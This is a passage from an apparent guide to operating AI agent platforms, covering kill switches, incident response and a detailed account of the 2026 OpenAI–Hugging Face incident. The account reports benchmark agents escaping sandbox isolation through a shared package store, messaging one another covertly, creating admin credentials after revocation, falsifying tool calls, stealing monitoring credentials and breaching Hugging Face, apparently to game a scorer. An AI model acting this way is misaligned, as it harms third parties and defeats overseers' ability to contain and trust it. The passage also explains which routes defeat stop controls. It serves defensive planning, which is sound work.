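An organisation that runs its own agent platform still depends on model suppliers unless it uses models it can store and run itself. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), based on a customer-support system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, reports that suppliers force a change of model roughly every 12 months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and OpenAI at least six months for most models, according to Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026).

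Many developers miss the deadline for replacing a retired model or service. Kim studied open-source projects that used them, and estimates that 82 per cent of switches to a replacement came after the shutdown. Some of these projects were probably inactive, since only 40 per cent of the late switches were clearly repairs to something broken. Late switches were least common when developers had the longest notice. OpenAI gave a year's warning before closing one of its interfaces, and only about 13 per cent of the switches came late.

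Projects that already had a layer for switching between models were late about as often as the others. Only 4.5 per cent of the change descriptions mentioned a test suite. A few failures were silent; for example, one application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A platform team can avoid these problems by recording each model's retirement date in the registry and starting to test its successor as soon as the supplier announces the date. With 60 days' notice, a four-week trial leaves a month to fix any problems.

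## Stopping agents: pause, revocation and incident response

Rolling back a faulty version changes what new sessions run, but existing sessions continue until someone stops them. People call the tool for stopping them a "kill switch". The term covers five different actions, each of which can leave something running.

### What continues after each action

| Action | What stops | What may continue |
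|---|---|---|
| Pause a session | The harness makes no more model calls | A command already running in the sandbox, sub-agents, jobs on other services |
| End a session | The harness and the sandbox shut down for good | Sub-agents with their own sessions, queued and scheduled jobs |
| Revoke its credentials | Services refuse its requests | The session itself, and any credentials the agent found or created |
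| Cut its network access | Nothing enters or leaves the sandbox | Code inside the sandbox, and anything the agent started elsewhere |
| Stop the whole fleet | Every session pauses or ends | Programs that agents left on other machines, and agents run by outside partners |

None of these actions reverses a change the agent has already made.

If Maya pauses her coding agent just after it starts a 20-minute build on another service, the build continues and may publish its result. Sub-agents with their own sessions also continue, and there may be more than a hundred of them. The platform should therefore record each session's parent and apply every stop to the whole tree of sessions.

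Killing the harness process may not end a session on a platform that recovers from crashes. The platform may treat the kill as an ordinary failure, start a new harness and continue from the log. To end the session, the engineer has to record the stop in the session log, and every new harness has to check for it before doing anything else.

Revocation covers only the credentials the platform knows about, and the agent keeps running without them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, revoked credentials that OpenAI's agents were using to attack it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent considered making a new credential, while another thought an overloaded server was causing the refusals and decided to wait.

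Cutting an agent's network access is usually the quickest way to limit harm, because it doesn't depend on the harness or any outside service. The block has to cover internal services as well as the internet. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the platform may also have to close existing ones.

The gateway can reject every model call to stop the whole fleet. Each agent in the example fleet makes a call about every 80 seconds, so most of the 400 to 500 running sessions would halt within a minute and a half. A long test or a script left in the background would continue until the platform froze its sandbox.

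### The order for a suspected compromise

If Maya's agent has merely misunderstood her, she can pause it and explain. If an attacker may be steering the agent, or it has gone well outside its task, a safer order is:

1. Cut the sandbox's network access, including access to internal services.
2. Pause the session and its sub-agents, and freeze their sandboxes.
3. Revoke their credentials, starting with any that can create others.
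4. Save the evidence.
5. Look for other sessions with the same signs or the same shared services, and stop those too.
6. Tell outsiders who may be affected.
7. End the sessions and rebuild whatever the agents may have changed.

Responders cut an agent's network access before revoking its credentials because an agent that is refused access may look for another way in. Freezing a sandbox preserves its memory, so responders can spend a few minutes revoking credentials before they save evidence, or two people can do both at once. If an attack on outsiders is still going on, responders should notify them without waiting to finish the earlier steps.

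The first evidence to copy is the sandbox's memory and its list of running programs, which disappear when the sandbox shuts down. Logs that the agent might be able to alter come next, along with the contents of shared services it could write to. The session log, the gateway and proxy logs and the version number usually last longer, unless a retention limit is about to delete them.

Incomplete records of this kind hampered the July investigation. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Container resets had removed parts of the record. On 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the service that stored their messages to one another. OpenAI copied the messages the next day, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't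 rule out that agents had edited them, though they thought it unlikely. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. A gateway log that the agents couldn't access would make such changes easier to find.

Investigators also need to know how the systems were configured during the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved and which safeguards were active. A team that rebuilds its systems before saving their configuration may be unable to determine either.

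### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal package store, with a credential they shared.

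About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't solve a task looked for another way to pass.

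The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's accounts and the independent investigation. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start to reply. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access. |
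| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic makes the store unavailable. Responders discover the administrator access, take the store offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt store. |
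| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board in the store. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials in public data and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
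| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads responders to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI establishes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face. |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against treating this as the full extent of the damage, since the agents also accessed an internal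 database and a stored object containing 136 keys.

Hugging Face describes the attacker as one agent, whereas Wijk and colleagues counted about 700. A company under attack may see only one campaign when many agents share the same tools and route in. Hugging Face's reconstruction also begins on 9 July, a day after OpenAI's evidence of internet access. These dates don't conflict, because Hugging Face relied largely on logs it had recovered from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over.

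The disagreement about motive matters more in practice. Hugging Face and OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but expected the scorer to reject answers they hadn't earned. If that is right, protecting the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

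The investigators' analysis identified eleven agents as the attack's main coordinators, and all of them had stopped by early on 12 July, before Hugging Face intervened. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended many of the runs, but couldn't identify it. Activity fell sharply, but other agents continued for more than a day, so stopping the agents that seem to be in charge is not enough.

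### Where the response failed

The package store undermined the isolation between sandboxes, because a shared service that agents can write to is a hidden link between them. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access and removed the shared credential, but agents could still leave messages. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by 16:01 the next day.

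Because the agents shared a credential, they were hard to tell apart at the store and could not be cut off individually. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to create a new administrator credential. Deleting the accounts those earlier agents had created would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could create more. Revocation has to include the keys that issue credentials, and it isn't complete until someone has searched shared storage for copies.

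The logs recorded most of what happened. The agents openly discussed their plans in their reasoning and messages, and OpenAI could later trace the behaviour to training runs in May. But nobody could have read this material during the attack. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access to analyse it afterwards, and they warn that the AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes.

OpenAI's monitoring had a gap like the one Anthropic found in its evaluations. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents more closely than that of research workloads. Ordinary security monitoring still worked. OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack.

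The clearest failure was the response to that alert. The responders correctly found that agents in an ExploitGym run, which were supposed to be isolated, were using the store to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. Both uses were outside the task. This was enough to justify a pause even without proof of damage, but the run continued.

An internal team had noticed similar activity in late May, but when responders investigated the outage on 5 July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI handled the July problem as a software flaw. It blocked the flaw, reported it to the supplier and restarted the evaluations. It doesn't seem to have asked why so many agents were trying to exploit the store, or what they would do once the flaw was gone.

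It also seems to have been unclear who could stop an agent, since OpenAI's later plans include deciding who may pause or end an agent's activity. The response on 19 July was much firmer but still slow. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Pausing the runs 30 minutes after the alert would have stopped them about two hours before they read the secrets.

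Stopping everything then took days. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. Staff reported on 23 July that all workloads using models from the research model's family had shut down, but they later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. An organisation can stop only the agents it can find, so a complete agent registry is useful here too.

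### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, required microVMs there and restricted outgoing connections. It also changed how it responds to alerts:

- **Notification.** OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
- **Pausing.** If staff who receive such a page can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
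- **Automatic termination.** OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.
- **Wider stops.** It is also building a tool that can halt every workload of one kind, such as all runs of a particular evaluation.

Staff therefore have to pause agents manually after 30 minutes. If notification takes the full 30 minutes and the decision takes another 30, agents can continue for an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recovered actions for 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, an average of 320 an hour. At that rate, agents could do a lot of damage in an hour.

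The more important change is that a run must stop by default, unless the responders can show that the alert was false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule it would have had to stop, because the responders had already confirmed that the alert was real.

OpenAI's evidence for its safeguards comes mostly from replays and new tests. In preliminary experiments, the harness and system prompt it uses for customers' coding agents cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99 per cent. A second model that reviews tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. These results are encouraging, but safeguards designed after an incident would be expected to catch that incident. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's response or its planned changes.

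None of this shows whether staff meet the 30-minute targets. The best evidence would be the time from alert to pause for every severe alert since August, including night-time alerts and false alarms.

### Automatic stops and their costs

Pausing a session automatically would remove the delay, but it would also act on every false alarm. The example fleet's monitor raises about 110 alerts a day, of which about 100 are false. If each alert paused only its own session, about 1 per cent of sessions would have to wait for a reviewer, whereas stopping the whole fleet on each alert would halt it about every 13 minutes.

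An automatic fleet stop therefore needs stronger evidence, such as alerts from several sessions at once. If the 100 false alarms arrived independently over the day, five or more would fall within the same ten-minute interval about once every nine days, and eight or more about once in 26 years. The real rate would be higher because alarms cluster.

Stopping the example fleet costs about $145 directly, because restoring 500 half-finished sessions after their caches expire costs about 29 cents each. Delayed and half-finished work can cost far more. For a false alarm or an ordinary fault, the platform can let agents take the same clean-up actions it allows when they reach a spending limit. After a suspected compromise, a person should finish the work, because the agent might misuse that permission.

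Automatic stops also give outsiders a way to disrupt a service. Someone could post text in public bug reports that leads agents to request a forbidden address. The egress rule would block every request, but the alerts could stop the whole fleet. To limit this, the platform can pause only the sessions that read the text and block other sessions from reading it. Before it stops the whole fleet, it can page someone and wait a few minutes for an answer. An attacker would then also have to deceive a person, or attack when nobody responds to the page.

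Stop controls need protection from the agents. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool, and the company warns that future models may attack the systems that control them. Stop controls should have separate administrator accounts and run where agents cannot reach them over the network.

How readily a platform should stop agents depends on what they can do and who is waiting for them. OpenAI's evaluation involved agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards, and a pause would only have delayed some test results, so automatic pausing was clearly worth the delay. An outage matters more for a customer-service fleet, whose agents can usually do less harm. The platform could revoke their ability to issue refunds or change records while letting them continue to answer questions.

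### Owners and drills

Every shift needs a named person who may stop any session, or the whole fleet, without asking permission, and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't answer. The team that runs the agents shouldn't be able to overrule either of them during an incident, because it has an incentive to let an interesting or expensive run finish.

Restarting should be a separate decision, made by a different person. OpenAI stopped its cyber evaluations in early July but restarted them before anyone had dealt with the agents' behaviour. Before approving a restart, the owner should know why the agents acted as they did and which routes they used. A small group of agents should then run under close observation. At OpenAI, this might have revealed the new message board while only a few agents were using it.

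Incident response needs full cover at weekends. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

A drill should measure what continues after a stop. The team can start a harmless session with a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a test credential, copy the credential elsewhere, and then give the order to end everything. An invented result might look like this:

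| What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's last model call | 70 seconds after the order |
| The sub-agent's last model call | 75 seconds after the order |
| The last request a service accepted from the copied credential | 11 minutes after the order |
| The scheduled job | Ran at midnight |

The drill revealed two faults for the team to fix. They would have counted it as a success if they had checked only whether the agents stopped.

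On-call staff also need to practise deciding whether to stop a run. A trainer can give them the facts that OpenAI's responders had on 27 June, leave out what happened next, and ask whether they would stop the run. Some drills should be unannounced and take place at a weekend, with the first person on the list unavailable.

The team should also rehearse the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial providers' models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its systems. A team can choose such a model beforehand and test it on old logs.

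### Telling people outside

When OpenAI began its investigation on 19 July, it didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials its investigation had turned up and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the outside account the agents had used to store files.

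The match depended on details that two security teams could compare. A useful first notice therefore lists the addresses, accounts and times involved, identifies any exposed credentials without including them in full, and names someone who can answer questions. The sender should also state whether the activity has stopped, but doesn't need to know the cause or the full extent of the damage before sending the notice.

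Early notices will contain mistakes. Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July, while it was still assessing the effects on customers, and later corrected what it had said about the attack's duration, the datasets and the role of outside organisations. Dubach defends these dated corrections as a record of what the company knew and when. Even with its mistakes, the first notice did less harm than silence would have, because users could start replacing their access tokens that day.

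Dubach also recommends that incident owners have a tested way to contact affected third parties. For an agent fleet, this means a list of security contacts at every service the agents use, and a general address for any organisation they reach by mistake. The agents were directing the attack from a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal, so Hugging Face also needed Modal to shut them out. Responders may need help from a company that was not the target, so its contact details belong on the list too.
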